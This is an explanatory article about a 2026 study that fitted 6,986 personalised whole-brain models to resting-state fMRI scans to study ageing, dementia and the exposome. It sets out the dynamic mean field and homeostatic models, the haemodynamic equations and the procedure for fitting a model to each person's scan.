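# The 6,986 digital brain twins built to study ageing, dementia and the exposome

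## What was built, and the ideas needed to follow it

A digital brain twin is a computer model of brain activity with parameters fitted to one person's brain scan. On 23 November 2026 an international team reported in the journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that it had built 6,986 of them, each for a different person, covering ages 18 to 100 and 16 countries. Some of these people were healthy, and others had mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal degeneration. Each model simulates activity in 90 connected brain regions. The team compared the fitted models and found that they varied with age, sex, diagnosis and living conditions.

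The first author is Rubén Herzog of the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Physics and Complex Systems (IFISC) in Palma de Mallorca, a joint centre of the University of the Balearic Islands and Spain's national research council. The corresponding author is Agustín Ibáñez, a Chilean neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin. According to Herzog's IFISC profile page, *Ruben Herzog*, his doctorate in Valparaíso used whole-brain models to study states of consciousness, including those induced by psychedelic drugs, and he then worked in Chile on imaging markers of neurodegenerative disease. The twins combine these two lines of work. *An integrated computational approach for diversity-sensitive personalized medicine*, which Herzog co-wrote with Coronel-Oliveros, Gatica and others, also lists him at the Latin American Brain Health Institute in Santiago.

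Fitting the models took nearly two years of computation and more than three million simulations, an average of at least 430 per person. The team has released the simulations, data and code to other scientists, according to Alberto Vazquez (2026) in *Crean gemelos digitales de casi 7 mil cerebros para estudiar el envejecimiento*.

This account of the study relies on the university release that announced it, a note from Herzog's institute (IFISC) and press reports. The press reports describe the findings in words, without effect sizes or a list of the cohorts that supplied the scans. The IFISC note, *A new mathematical model endows Digital Twins of the human brain*, is mainly about a companion paper on the model itself. It is dated 15 October 2026, more than five weeks before the journal's date, yet already describes the twin study as published.

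### What the team means by a twin

In *Crean copias digitales de los cerebros de casi 7.000 personas*, Gladys Vázquez (2026) quotes Ibáñez, who describes a digital twin as a personalised computational model built from a functional MRI scan. The model simulates how brain regions communicate and how the signals that activate neurons balance those that regulate them. The researchers adjust it until it reproduces aspects of the participant's brain activity.

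A twin models only some aspects of a person's brain. It consists of equations that are the same for everybody, with some adjustable numbers in them. Running the equations produces an artificial scan. If it doesn't look like the person's real scan, the researchers change the numbers and run the equations again, and they use the numbers that give the closest match in that person's twin. Two people's twins differ only in these fitted numbers and any other personal data in the model.

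Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions and represents each region by a few quantities, such as an average firing rate. The human cerebral cortex contains roughly 16 billion neurons, so each region holds, on average, well over a hundred million of them. Neuroscientists generally think that a memory depends on the strength of particular connections between particular neurons. The twin does not model individual neurons, so it cannot contain a person's memories. Several newspapers nonetheless wrote of digital copies of brains. Alberto Vazquez reports that the scientists made clear that the models are not exact copies of the human mind and give no access to thoughts or memories, but his article is a repost from a regional news site, so it is weak evidence of what they said.

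Other groups use similar terms for somewhat different things. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (Hashemi, Depannemaecker and colleagues, 2026) defines a virtual brain twin as a personalised digital replica that integrates a person's structural and functional brain data. *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins*, an introduction from the European neuroscience infrastructure EBRAINS, stresses predictions that a clinician can interpret and use to choose a treatment. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) follows a stricter popular usage, which reserves the term for a system that could learn and adapt like the original brain.

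### What the scanner records

The scans came from resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging (resting-state fMRI). The participant lies still in the scanner with no task to perform, usually for five to ten minutes, while the machine takes a picture of the whole brain every second or two. Having no task is practical for dementia research because people who can no longer follow complicated instructions can often still lie in a scanner. Hospitals in different countries can also run much the same procedure, since they only need to translate the request to keep still.

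An fMRI scanner detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, hardly affects the scanner's magnetic field until it gives up its oxygen, when it disturbs the field slightly. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the tissue consumes, so the signal from that patch rises. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The signal is slow and coarse. A burst of neural activity lasting a fraction of a second produces a rise that peaks about five seconds later and takes even longer to fade. The smallest unit in a typical image is a cube about three millimetres across, containing several hundred thousand neurons.

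To get from these pictures to something a model can imitate, researchers average the BOLD signal within each region. With 90 regions, that leaves 90 wavy lines per person, each with a few hundred points. The usual next step is to ask which lines rise and fall together. For two regions with signals *x* and *y*, the standard measure is the correlation

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

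where *t* runs over the pictures in the scan, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two signals. The result is 1 if the signals move in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Neuroscientists call this functional connectivity. Ninety regions make 4,005 pairs, so one person's functional connectivity is a table of 4,005 correlations.

Despite its name, functional connectivity is a statistical relation, and it can exist between two regions with no direct link, for example when a third region drives both. The connectome is a map of the physical links, the bundles of nerve fibres that run between regions, with an estimated strength for each. Researchers usually estimate it with a different kind of MRI, which tracks the movement of water along the fibres. A whole-brain model uses the connectome as the wiring through which its simulated regions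 influence one another, then produces simulated functional connectivity to compare with the real scan.

### Excitation and inhibition

Each region contains both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Excitatory neurons make the neurons they contact more likely to fire, mostly by releasing the chemical glutamate. Inhibitory neurons make their targets less likely to fire, mostly by releasing gamma-aminobutyric acid (GABA). Because excitatory neurons also excite one another, activity in a network can grow uncontrollably when there is too little inhibition, and it nearly stops when there is too much.

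IFISC compares the brain's control of this balance to a thermostat. Healthy circuits continually adjust their own connections to stay between hyperexcitability, an uncontrolled surge of activity that can cause epileptic seizures or damage tissue, and quiescence, an almost complete shutdown. The twins use the homeostatic dynamic mean field model, which includes a version of this self-regulation in which every region tunes its own inhibition as the simulation runs.

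Researchers are particularly interested in this balance because many existing drugs, including sedatives and epilepsy treatments, act on GABA or glutamate. But fMRI does not measure the balance, and other methods for estimating it in a living person are indirect or cover only a small part of the brain at a time.

### Why a scan is not enough

If two 70-year-olds are scanned in the same scanner, the correlation between two frontal regions might be 0.6 in one person and 0.3 in the other. Even if this difference is real and repeatable, it doesn't show the cause. The second person may have lost some of the fibres between the two regions. Inhibition in one region may have grown stronger, so that it responds less to the other, or excitation may have weakened. The neurons may also behave identically in both people, while stiffer blood vessels in the second blur the BOLD signal. This is a serious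 possibility in any study of ageing, because blood vessels age too. A treatment for one of these causes could be useless or harmful for another.

Statistics applied to the scans can show that two groups of brains differ, and a machine-learning system can sort patients from healthy people with some accuracy, but neither identifies which neural process produced the difference. The twins address this problem with biophysical models, whose parameters stand for biological quantities. Researchers can raise the inhibition in a simulated region, compute the resulting scan, and compare it with the real one. From the fitted models, the team estimated three kinds of quantity that the scanner does not record: the level of neural activity, its variability over time, and the balance between excitation and inhibition.

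Fitting the model to a scan gives an estimate that holds if the equations are a fair description of the brain and no other combination of parameter values would have matched the scan just as well. Each condition needs its own evidence. 张 (2026) therefore goes too far in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, by describing the key difficulty of linking brain signals to biological processes as solved.

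### The three diagnoses

Dementia is a decline in thinking serious enough to end a person's independence. It has many causes, and the study included people with two of the diseases that lead to it and people at an earlier stage.

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Two proteins, amyloid and tau, build up abnormally in the brain, and neurons lose their connections and die. The first symptom is usually trouble remembering recent events. Frontotemporal degeneration is a group of rarer diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes, behind the forehead and the temples. Memory may remain fairly good at first, but a person may become impulsive, apathetic or indifferent to other people's feelings, or may gradually lose the ability to produce or understand language. Frontotemporal degeneration often begins before 65, and doctors sometimes mistake it for a psychiatric illness.

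Mild cognitive impairment is a level of ability at which people do measurably worse on tests of memory or thinking than others their age, but still manage their own lives. Some go on to develop Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, some stay as they are for years, and some return to normal. The group therefore probably includes some people with early Alzheimer's disease and some without it, which makes any average difference between this group and healthy people harder to interpret.

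### The exposome, and the gaps in earlier research

Besides disease and age, the team wanted to study the exposome, which is the whole set of physical and social conditions a person is exposed to over a lifetime. *Aging Brains*, an explainer from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), lists physical conditions such as air pollution, green space, temperature, drought and water quality, and social conditions such as income, inequality, unemployment, gender equality and political rights. These conditions tend to occur together and accumulate, so a researcher who studies one at a time may attribute another's effect to it. Ibáñez argues on the education site Neurotorium that physical and social exposures together speed up ageing much more than individual factors do.

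The explainer concerns an earlier project that Ibáñez helped to lead. *The exposome of brain aging across 34 countries* (Legaz, Moguilner and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,701 people and 73 exposures using "brain clocks", machine-learning systems that estimate a person's age from brain data. If the estimate is higher than the person's real age, the brain counts as having aged faster than usual. The researchers assigned each participant the exposure figures for their country of residence in the year of the scan. According to OHBM, the exposures taken together predicted the gap between estimated and real age better than any single exposure did.

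A brain clock reduces a lot of data to a single number that isn't tied to a biological mechanism. Two 60-year-olds whose brains both look 66 may have reached that point for quite different reasons. The twin study covers fewer people and countries, but it replaces the single number with a set of parameters, each with a proposed meaning in terms of neural activity.

Ibáñez and colleagues had set out their complaints about the existing research before the twins appeared. In *Nature Communications* in December 2025, *Computational whole-body-exposome models for global precision brain health* (2025) described the field as fragmented and named these gaps:

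- Most research draws on limited cohorts.
- The datasets fit together poorly, so that information on the brain, the rest of the body and the person's surroundings stays in separate places.
- Theories rarely connect measurements of the brain with factors outside it.
- They also rarely capture how differently individuals change over time.

Legaz and colleagues added that most studies of brain ageing neglect combinations of physical, social and political exposures across diverse parts of the world. Hashemi and colleagues share the team's concern about individuals, but apply it to medicine in general, where trials report what works across a population and often overlook the variation within it.

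The twins address some items on this list better than others. They cover 16 countries and ages 18 to 100, which widens the evidence, and applying one kind of model to everyone puts healthy people and three groups of patients on a common scale. They tell us less about how individuals change over time. According to 张, the team's next step is to test whether the twins can predict how a person changes, with time or after an intervention.

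Ibáñez told Gladys Vázquez that the twins are valuable for studying mechanisms that might explain why some people develop neurodegenerative disease and others do not, and that they might eventually help guide interventions for individual patients. For that, a model has to match a scan and also keep working when a researcher changes something in it, such as the effect of a drug. IFISC reports that earlier whole-brain models, with inhibition set from outside, often lost synchrony or crashed when researchers made such changes.

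## The equations that run one simulated brain

The twins use the homeostatic dynamic mean field model (HDMF), which extends the older dynamic mean field model (DMF). In the DMF, each brain region contains one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The simulation advances in steps of about a millisecond or less. At each step, it adds up the electrical current reaching each population, converts that current into a firing rate, and uses the rate to update the synapses, the contacts through which neurons affect one another. The state of the synapses then determines the currents at the next step. The HDMF also updates the strength of inhibition at each step. A separate set of equations turns the neural activity into an artificial BOLD signal.

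### One region and its two populations

The DMF is a simplification of a network of spiking neurons, simulated cells that each add up their inputs and fire a brief pulse when the total reaches a threshold. The version in *Dynamical consequences of regional heterogeneity in the brain's transcriptional landscape* (Deco, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2021) comes from a network with 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory neurons. Simulating each cell would take far too long, so the DMF keeps one average firing rate for each population. The rates and currents depend on each other (*Recent Progress in Brain Network Models for Medical Applications*), so the equations have to be solved together. The averaging discards the timing of individual pulses and any differences between cells in the same population.

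For region *i*, the current into the excitatory population is

Iᴱᵢ = wᴱI₀ + w₊JᴺSᴱᵢ + GJᴺ ΣⱼCᵢⱼSᴱⱼ − JᵢSᴵᵢ

The raised letters E and I mark the excitatory and inhibitory populations, and the raised N marks a type of synapse. None of them is a power. Hoheisel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling reveals neurobiological contributions to static and dynamic functional connectivity patterns*, give the symbols these meanings:

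- wᴱI₀ is a constant background current from outside the modelled network, where I₀ is the current and wᴱ its weight for excitatory neurons.
- w₊JᴺSᴱᵢ is the excitation that the population sends back to itself. Jᴺ is the strength of excitatory synapses, and w₊ is an additional weight for these local connections.
- GJᴺ ΣⱼCᵢⱼSᴱⱼ is the excitation arriving from all other regions *j*. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between regions *i* and *j*, and G is the global coupling strength.
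- JᵢSᴵᵢ is the inhibition from the region's own inhibitory neurons, with strength Jᵢ. It has a minus sign because it reduces the current.

Sᴱ and Sᴵ describe how active the synapses are. *Task-Driven Activity Reduces the Cortical Activity Space of the Brain* defines them as the average fraction of open channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that let current through. The DMF assumes that excitation acts through NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, and that inhibition acts through GABA-A receptors.

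The inhibitory population has a simpler equation:

Iᴵᵢ = wᴵI₀ + JᴺSᴱᵢ − Sᴵᵢ

Inhibitory neurons receive background current, excitation from their own region and inhibition from one another. They receive no direct input from other regions, because all long-range connections in the model run between excitatory populations. Another region can therefore strengthen local inhibition only by exciting the local excitatory neurons.

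### From current to firing rate

The same kind of curve converts current into firing rate in both populations. For the excitatory neurons it is

rᴱᵢ = (aᴱIᴱᵢ − bᴱ) / (1 − exp[−dᴱ(aᴱIᴱᵢ − bᴱ)])

where rᴱᵢ is the average number of pulses per neuron per second, in hertz (Hz). The inhibitory population has its own constants a, b and d. *Evolution With Purpose* (2026), which searches for the parameter values that best fit a DMF to brain scans, keeps these constants fixed at values from earlier work:

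| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| aᴱ | steepness of the excitatory curve | 310 per nanocoulomb |
| bᴱ | firing threshold | 125 Hz |
| dᴱ | curvature near the threshold | 0.16 s |
| τᴱ | time constant of excitatory synapses | 100 ms |
| τᴵ | time constant of inhibitory synapses | 10 ms |
| γ | synaptic gain | 0.641 |

Currents in the model are fractions of a nanoampere (nA). Multiplying a current in nanoamperes by aᴱ gives a number in hertz, and subtracting bᴱ gives its distance from the threshold. Well above the threshold, the exponential term almost disappears and the rate rises along a straight line, by 310 Hz for each additional nanoampere. Well below it, the rate approaches zero. Putting these constants into the formula gives the following rates:

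| Current (nA) | Firing rate (Hz) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 0.377 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 5.8 |
| 0.45 | 16.1 |
| 0.50 | 30.2 |

Studies that use the DMF usually aim for about 3 Hz in the excitatory population, a rate Deco and colleagues describe as consistent with experimental data. Increasing the current by a third, from the 0.377 nA that produces this rate to 0.50 nA, makes the neurons fire ten times as fast. The current is the difference between excitation and inhibition, so a modest error in either can make a region's firing rate far from realistic.

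### From firing rate to synaptic activity

The firing rates then change the synapses:

dSᴱᵢ/dt = −Sᴱᵢ/τᴱ + (1 − Sᴱᵢ)γrᴱᵢ + σνᵢ(t)

dSᴵᵢ/dt = −Sᴵᵢ/τᴵ + rᴵᵢ + σνᵢ(t)

The left side of each equation is the speed at which synaptic activity changes. Open channels close at a rate set by τ, while firing opens more of them. The time constant of excitatory synapses is ten times that of inhibitory ones, so the effect of a burst of excitation lasts longer. The factor (1 − Sᴱᵢ) is the fraction of excitatory channels that are still closed, and it keeps Sᴱ from rising past 1.

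The effect of this ceiling is easy to calculate. Leaving out the noise and setting the change to zero gives the level at which excitatory synapses settle:

Sᴱ = γτᴱrᴱ / (1 + γτᴱrᴱ)

Excitatory synaptic activity is 0.16 at a firing rate of 3 Hz and 0.66 at 30 Hz, so a tenfold increase in firing produces only about a fourfold increase in synaptic activity. Without noise, inhibitory synaptic activity settles at Sᴵ = τᴵrᴵ, which is 0.04 for a population firing at 4 Hz.

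The term σνᵢ(t) adds random noise, drawn separately for each population. *Task-Driven Activity Reduces the Cortical Activity Space of the Brain* uses an amplitude of 0.01. The noise represents influences that the model leaves out. Without it, a DMF at ordinary settings would settle into constant values, and functional connectivity could not be calculated because it depends on fluctuations. Because of the noise, running a simulation twice with the same parameters gives two different artificial scans.

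### Coupling the regions

The connectome supplies Cᵢⱼ. It usually comes from diffusion MRI, which shows the relative strengths of connections but not how much current each one delivers. The model therefore multiplies every connection strength by a single number, G, to set the overall scale. The best value of G depends partly on how the researchers scaled their connectome. Deco and colleagues found a best value of 2.1 for a brain of 68 regions. Hoheisel and colleagues scaled their connectome differently and searched from 0 to 10, so their values are not directly comparable with Deco's.

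Some versions also include the time signals take to travel between regions. *Personalized Connectome-Based Modeling in Patients with Semi-Acute Phase TBI*, a study of traumatic brain injury, replaces the current activity of a distant region with its activity a short time earlier, using a separate delay for each pair of regions.

If G is too small, each region mostly follows its own noise, and even strongly connected regions show little correlation. If G is too large, excitation can feed on itself. A simplified calculation with the constants above shows where this begins. Suppose that all regions are identical, inhibition stays fixed, and every excitatory population fires at 3 Hz. Let W be the total strength of excitatory input to a region:

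W = w₊Jᴺ + GJᴺ ΣⱼCᵢⱼ

If firing rises everywhere by 1 Hz, Sᴱ eventually rises by about 0.045. The current then rises by 0.045W, and since each additional nanoampere adds about 90 Hz at this point on the curve, the rate rises by a further 4.1W Hz. This increase produces another in the same way. With W at 0.12 nA, each increase is about half the size of the previous one, and the initial 1 Hz rise grows to about 2 Hz. With W at 0.22 nA, it grows to about 10 Hz. Above about 0.25 nA, each increase is larger than the last, and firing rises until so many channels are open that further firing opens few more.

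The useful range lies just below this runaway. In this range, a disturbance can spread through much of the network, so distant regions begin to fluctuate together. *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality* (2026) varies G in a DMF and describes a phase transition, an abrupt change in the network's overall behaviour. Near the critical value of G, activity becomes more variable, correlations appear across long distances, and the model most closely matches the functional connectivity in real scans.

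How precisely a scan determines G depends on which features researchers try to match. Deco and colleagues matched average functional connectivity well over a broad range of G, and 2.1 stood out as the best value only when they also compared how connectivity changed during the scan. Hoheisel and colleagues, working with 200 healthy people, found that their DMF could reproduce average connectivity and how gradually a region's connections changed from one moment to the next. It could not reproduce how much each connection varied over time, or how often pairs of regions moved together between networks. These equations therefore seem unable to produce some of the changes in a real scan, at least with one connectome and the four adjustable parameters used in that study.

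The basic DMF also gives every region the same local circuit, apart from the strength of its inhibition, although real regions differ in their cells and receptors. When Deco and colleagues varied each region's excitability according to the activity of genes for excitatory and inhibitory receptors, the correlation between simulated and real functional connectivity rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The gain is small, but models with the gene data also did better than those with the same data rotated to the wrong places in the brain.

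### From neural activity to a simulated scan

The DMF describes activity at the scale of milliseconds (*Revealing the Relevant Spatiotemporal Scale Underlying Whole-Brain Dynamics*), but an fMRI scan is far slower. A haemodynamic model connects the two by describing how blood vessels respond to neural activity. Studies with the DMF generally use the Balloon-Windkessel model, named for how it treats the small veins, which swell like a balloon when more blood flows in.

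Hoheisel and colleagues feed excitatory synaptic activity into this model. A common form has four equations for each region, here without the region number:

du/dt = Sᴱ − κu − λ(f − 1)

df/dt = u

τ₀ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ₀ dq/dt = f[1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f)]/E₀ − v^(1/α)q/v

Neural activity raises *u*, a signal that widens the vessels, and *u* increases the blood flow *f*. The constants κ and λ bring the signal and the flow back towards rest. More flow increases the volume of blood in the veins, *v*, and changes the amount of haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen, *q*. The time blood takes to pass through the veins is τ₀, the stiffness of the veins depends on α, and E₀ is the fraction of oxygen that tissue removes from the blood at rest. Flow, volume and haemoglobin all equal 1 at rest. The BOLD signal follows from the last two:

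BOLD = V₀[k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

V₀ is the fraction of the tissue that is venous blood, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ depend on how the scanner responds to blood.

Commonly used values are λ = 0.41 per second, α = 0.32, E₀ = 0.34, V₀ = 0.02, k₁ = 2.38, k₂ = 2 and k₃ = 0.48. With these values, if the neural input rises from 0 to 0.1 and stays there, blood flow settles 24% above rest. Blood volume is then 7% higher, while the amount of oxygen-poor haemoglobin is 10% lower because fresh blood arrives faster than the tissue uses its oxygen. The BOLD signal rises by about 1%. Brief changes in neural activity largely disappear in this step because the vessels respond slowly.

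Researchers usually use these same constants for everyone in a study. If an older person's blood vessels respond more weakly than the constants imply, the simulated signal will be too strong. A fitting procedure that can adjust only the neural parameters may then change those to compensate.

Correlating the simulated BOLD signals gives the simulated functional connectivity. The whole calculation is demanding because simulating a ten-minute scan takes 600,000 one-millisecond steps, each of which updates every region. *Neural mass modeling for the masses* (2024), by Herzog and colleagues, reports that earlier DMF programs were so slow that they supported fewer than 100 regions. Their faster program, EBRAINS's *FastDMF*, handles between 90 and 1,000. According to decolab's *Fast simulator of the Dynamic Mean Field model of brain dynamics*, rewriting the neural equations in C++ made them run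 about three times as fast, and computing the BOLD signal in parallel roughly doubled the speed again.

### Inhibition calculated in advance

If inhibition is equal everywhere, a region with many strong connections fires faster than a poorly connected one because it receives more excitation. In connectomes, a few regions have far stronger connections than the rest. Stasinski, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *Homeodynamic feedback inhibition control in whole-brain simulations*, identify this unevenness as a frequent cause of overexcitation and implausible results.

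In the standard DMF, researchers deal with the problem by giving each region its own inhibitory strength Jᵢ, a method called feedback inhibition control. They choose these strengths before the main simulation so that every excitatory population fires at about 3 Hz. Doing this by trial and error takes many preliminary runs, with the researchers raising Jᵢ after each run where the rate is too high and lowering it where the rate is too low. Because each correction also changes the input to other regions, they have to adjust all the regions together, and they have to start again for every new value of G.

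The equations allow a shortcut. If every excitatory population fires at 3 Hz, then Sᴱ is about 0.16 everywhere. Inhibitory neurons receive input only from their own region, so Sᴵ is also the same everywhere. The regions then differ only in the current arriving from elsewhere, which is proportional to GΣⱼCᵢⱼ. To cancel that difference, inhibition has to increase in the same proportion:

Jᵢ = J₀ + kG ΣⱼCᵢⱼ

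where J₀ and k have the same values for all regions. The formula is approximate because it ignores noise. *High-order functional redundancy in ageing explained via alterations in the connectome* used a linear method of this kind, which Herzog and colleagues had proposed, to keep its regions at about 3 Hz. FastDMF also calculates the inhibition with a formula.

Either way, the values of Jᵢ suit only the conditions for which the researchers calculated them. Strengthening the excitatory synapses to imitate a drug, for example, changes how much inhibition each region needs. With the old values, some regions may fire several times too fast, because firing rate rises so steeply with current. Researchers can recalculate Jᵢ after every change, but that takes a lot of computation in a study with many people and many possible treatments. It also rules out studying how a circuit adapts while its conditions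 are changing.

### A rule that adjusts inhibition during the run

Other whole-brain models had included inhibition that adjusts itself. In *Local inhibitory plasticity tunes global brain dynamics* (2014), each region changed its inhibition until its activity reached a target. This model behaved consistently and matched real functional connectivity over most of the range of parameter values, while a comparison model with fixed inhibition behaved realistically only within a narrow range. Abeysuriya, Hadida and colleagues reached a similar result in *A biophysical model of dynamic balancing of excitation and inhibition*, using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from 55 people.

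Iván Mindlin, Carlos Coronel-Oliveros, Herzog and two colleagues brought this approach to the DMF in their 2026 *Network Neuroscience* paper, *The impact of homeostatic inhibitory plasticity in a generative biophysical model*. They introduced the HDMF, in which each Jᵢ changes during the simulation instead of staying fixed.

IFISC and a conference abstract of the work, *Abstract BARCCYN 2026* (2026), describe the rule in words without printing its equation. Related models use a simple formula, which *Hemispheric-Specific Coupling Improves Modeling of Functional Connectivity Using Wilson-Cowan Dynamics* (2025) gives for another model of excitatory and inhibitory populations. In the symbols of the DMF it becomes

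τₚ dJᵢ/dt = rᴵᵢ(rᴱᵢ − ρ)

where ρ is the target rate for excitatory neurons and τₚ sets how slowly inhibition adapts. If the excitatory neurons fire faster than ρ, the right side is positive and inhibition grows. If they fire more slowly, inhibition weakens. The inhibitory rate rᴵᵢ multiplies the difference, so inhibitory synapses change faster when the neurons behind them are active. The HDMF's own equation may contain further terms.

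The following example uses this general formula. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Mindlin and colleagues. A region has a target of 3 Hz, and its inhibitory neurons fire steadily at 4 Hz, which makes Sᴵ equal to 0.04. Its inhibitory strength Jᵢ starts at 1, so inhibition removes 0.04 nA from its input. Extra excitation from elsewhere then raises the net current to 0.402 nA, and the region fires at 6 Hz. With τₚ at 40 when time is in seconds, Jᵢ grows each second by a tenth of the excess rate. In the first second it therefore grows by 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3. Updating it once a second gives:

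| Time (s) | Inhibitory strength Jᵢ | Net current (nA) | Excitatory rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.402 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.390 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.384 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.381 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.378 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.377 | 3.0 |

The correction slows as the rate approaches its target. The extra excitation remains, but stronger inhibition now cancels it. If the excitation later disappeared, the region would fire below 3 Hz for a while and Jᵢ would fall back towards 1. A full simulation is more complicated because the inhibitory rate also changes, and each region's correction alters the input to the others.

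Coronel-Oliveros, Lehue and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-frequency whole-brain neural mass model with homeostatic feedback inhibition*, argue that such rules have an advantage over settings chosen beforehand because the researcher does not need to know in advance how all the parameters combine to affect excitability. The paper, which Ibáñez and Herzog also co-wrote, adds self-adjusting inhibition to a different model, designed to reproduce the brain's electrical rhythms. In their simulations, the rule sustained those rhythms over a much wider range of inputs than fixed inhibition did. They also warn against confusing hyperexcitability in a model, where strong input saturates the equations, with the medical condition in which a patient's neurons are too excitable.

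The HDMF may still need some preparation. According to the conference abstract, the team made the firing rates converge by matching a wide range of coupling strengths to parameters of the inhibitory synapses. This suggests that the rule works well only when its settings suit the value of G. Once the researchers have worked out that relationship, they can apply it to new simulations without searching for each region's inhibition again.

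Self-adjustment also changes how researchers should interpret a simulation. If they simulate a drug that strengthens excitation, firing rates would rise in a DMF with fixed inhibition, but an HDMF might compensate with stronger inhibition and keep rates nearly normal. The settled value of Jᵢ then gives useful information about the balance between excitation and inhibition, while average activity is less informative if all regions return to the same target. The team reports that the twins differ in activity level, so the model presumably allows this, for example through differences in the target or incomplete convergence.

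### What Mindlin and colleagues found

The conference abstract reports that the HDMF reproduced measurements of brain activity as well as the DMF did. IFISC specifies that it was equally accurate for functional connectivity from fMRI. Ordinary resting scans therefore give little reason to prefer either model. The case for the HDMF depends on its stability when conditions change and on the additional kinds of activity it can produce. The team found that it remained stable under simulated changes in neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond, without extra calculations to reset the inhibition.

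The HDMF also produced the slow waves characteristic of deep sleep and general anaesthesia. During these waves, many cortical neurons switch on and off together, between 0.5 and 4 times a second (de Chassey, 2026, *Making waves*). When people are awake, their neurons fire much more independently. IFISC states that the standard DMF could not generate slow waves. In the HDMF, changing how fast each region adapts takes the simulation from slow waves, through irregular oscillations, to the asynchronous activity of wakefulness.

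Delayed feedback is a likely cause of the cycles. In the worked example, firing responds to inhibition at once, so it settles smoothly. In the full model, synapses take time to respond, and inhibition can keep growing after it is strong enough. Activity then falls too far, inhibition weakens, and activity rises again. A thermostat with a slow heater makes the temperature swing for the same reason. Inhibition has to change within about a second to produce cycles of that length, but homeostatic changes at real synapses often take hours or days. The rule may therefore represent several faster processes that restrain neurons, so it would be risky to equate its speed with that of any one of them.

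Mindlin and colleagues then gave different regions different capacities to adapt. Some regions produced slow waves while others stayed in a wake-like state. IFISC calls these chimeric-like states and suggests that they could help researchers study sleepwalking and other parasomnias, disorders in which parts of the brain appear to be asleep while others are awake. According to the abstract, they could also help researchers study brain activity after a stroke.

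Such mixtures can occur in living brains. De Chassey reports that researchers induced sleep-like activity in the areas for movement and touch in awake mice, and that the affected side of the brain needed less recovery sleep afterwards. This supports the idea that sleep-like activity can be local, but it does not test whether differences in inhibitory adaptation produce it. The published descriptions of the HDMF include no comparison with recordings from sleepwalkers or stroke patients. For ordinary sleep, Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues fitted their other model to electrical recordings and fMRI taken at the same time from sleeping people. Lowering the excitability of the simulated neurons reproduced both the slow waves and the weaker connectivity of sleep.

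## Fitting a model to each person's scan

To build a twin, researchers clean a person's scan, average its signal within 90 regions and calculate functional connectivity. They then repeat the cycle of simulating, comparing and changing the parameters until the match stops improving or they reach a set number of simulations.

The HDMF removes one slow step, calculating each region's inhibition in advance. According to *Neural mass modeling for the masses*, the standard scripts for this step took more than two months on a 32-core cluster and had to be run again for each different connectome.

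### Preparing the scan

Most people move slightly between the pictures in an fMRI scan. Software lines the pictures up and then stretches the brain image to match a standard template, so that a given position corresponds to roughly the same anatomical spot in everyone. Next it removes signal changes that follow the head movements. It also removes changes that appear in the brain's fluid-filled spaces, because these come from breathing and heartbeat rather than neurons. Many laboratories then keep only slow fluctuations, with cycles of 10 to 100 seconds.

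Laboratories make different choices at each of these steps, and the choices affect the final correlations. Matching the template is also harder in dementia, because the fluid spaces grow as tissue shrinks, and part of a template region may end up covering fluid.

An atlas then assigns each position to a region. Herzog's earlier program, FastDMF, used the AAL90 atlas, which divides the brain by anatomy and includes some structures below the cortex. The twins also have 90 regions, so they may use the same atlas, but neither IFISC nor the press reports name the one used.

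A ten-minute scan with a picture every two seconds gives 300 values for each of the 90 regions, or 27,000 in all. Researchers use these values to calculate the correlation between every pair of regions, which gives 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 correlations.

### What counts as a match

The simplest measure of fit is the correlation between two lists of 4,005 numbers, one from the real scan and one from the simulated scan. A high correlation means that pairs of regions with strong connectivity in the person also have strong connectivity in the model.

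This measure ignores the overall level of connectivity. Suppose three pairs of regions have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the person, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the model. The two lists correlate perfectly, although the model's connectivity is half as strong. The average squared difference between the lists would reveal the error.

Neither calculation considers how connectivity changes during the scan. For that, researchers use functional connectivity dynamics (FCD). They calculate functional connectivity in short overlapping windows, often of 30 to 60 seconds, and then correlate every window with every other. If the brain keeps returning to the same pattern, many of these correlations are high. If it moves between different patterns, they spread over a wider range. The usual score is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the real and simulated distributions:

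D = max |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of window-to-window correlations that are no higher than *x*. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is also limited, because it does not depend on which regions produced the changes. Swapping the labels of the frontal and visual regions in the simulation would leave D the same.

Some researchers therefore combine measures. The developers of cuBNM, a software package for whole-brain models, minimised this cost in their main examples:

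cost = D + P − r

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated functional connectivity, and P is a penalty for unrealistic activity in the simulated neurons. The three terms have equal weight, which is a choice rather than something the data dictate. A different weighting could select different parameters for the same person.

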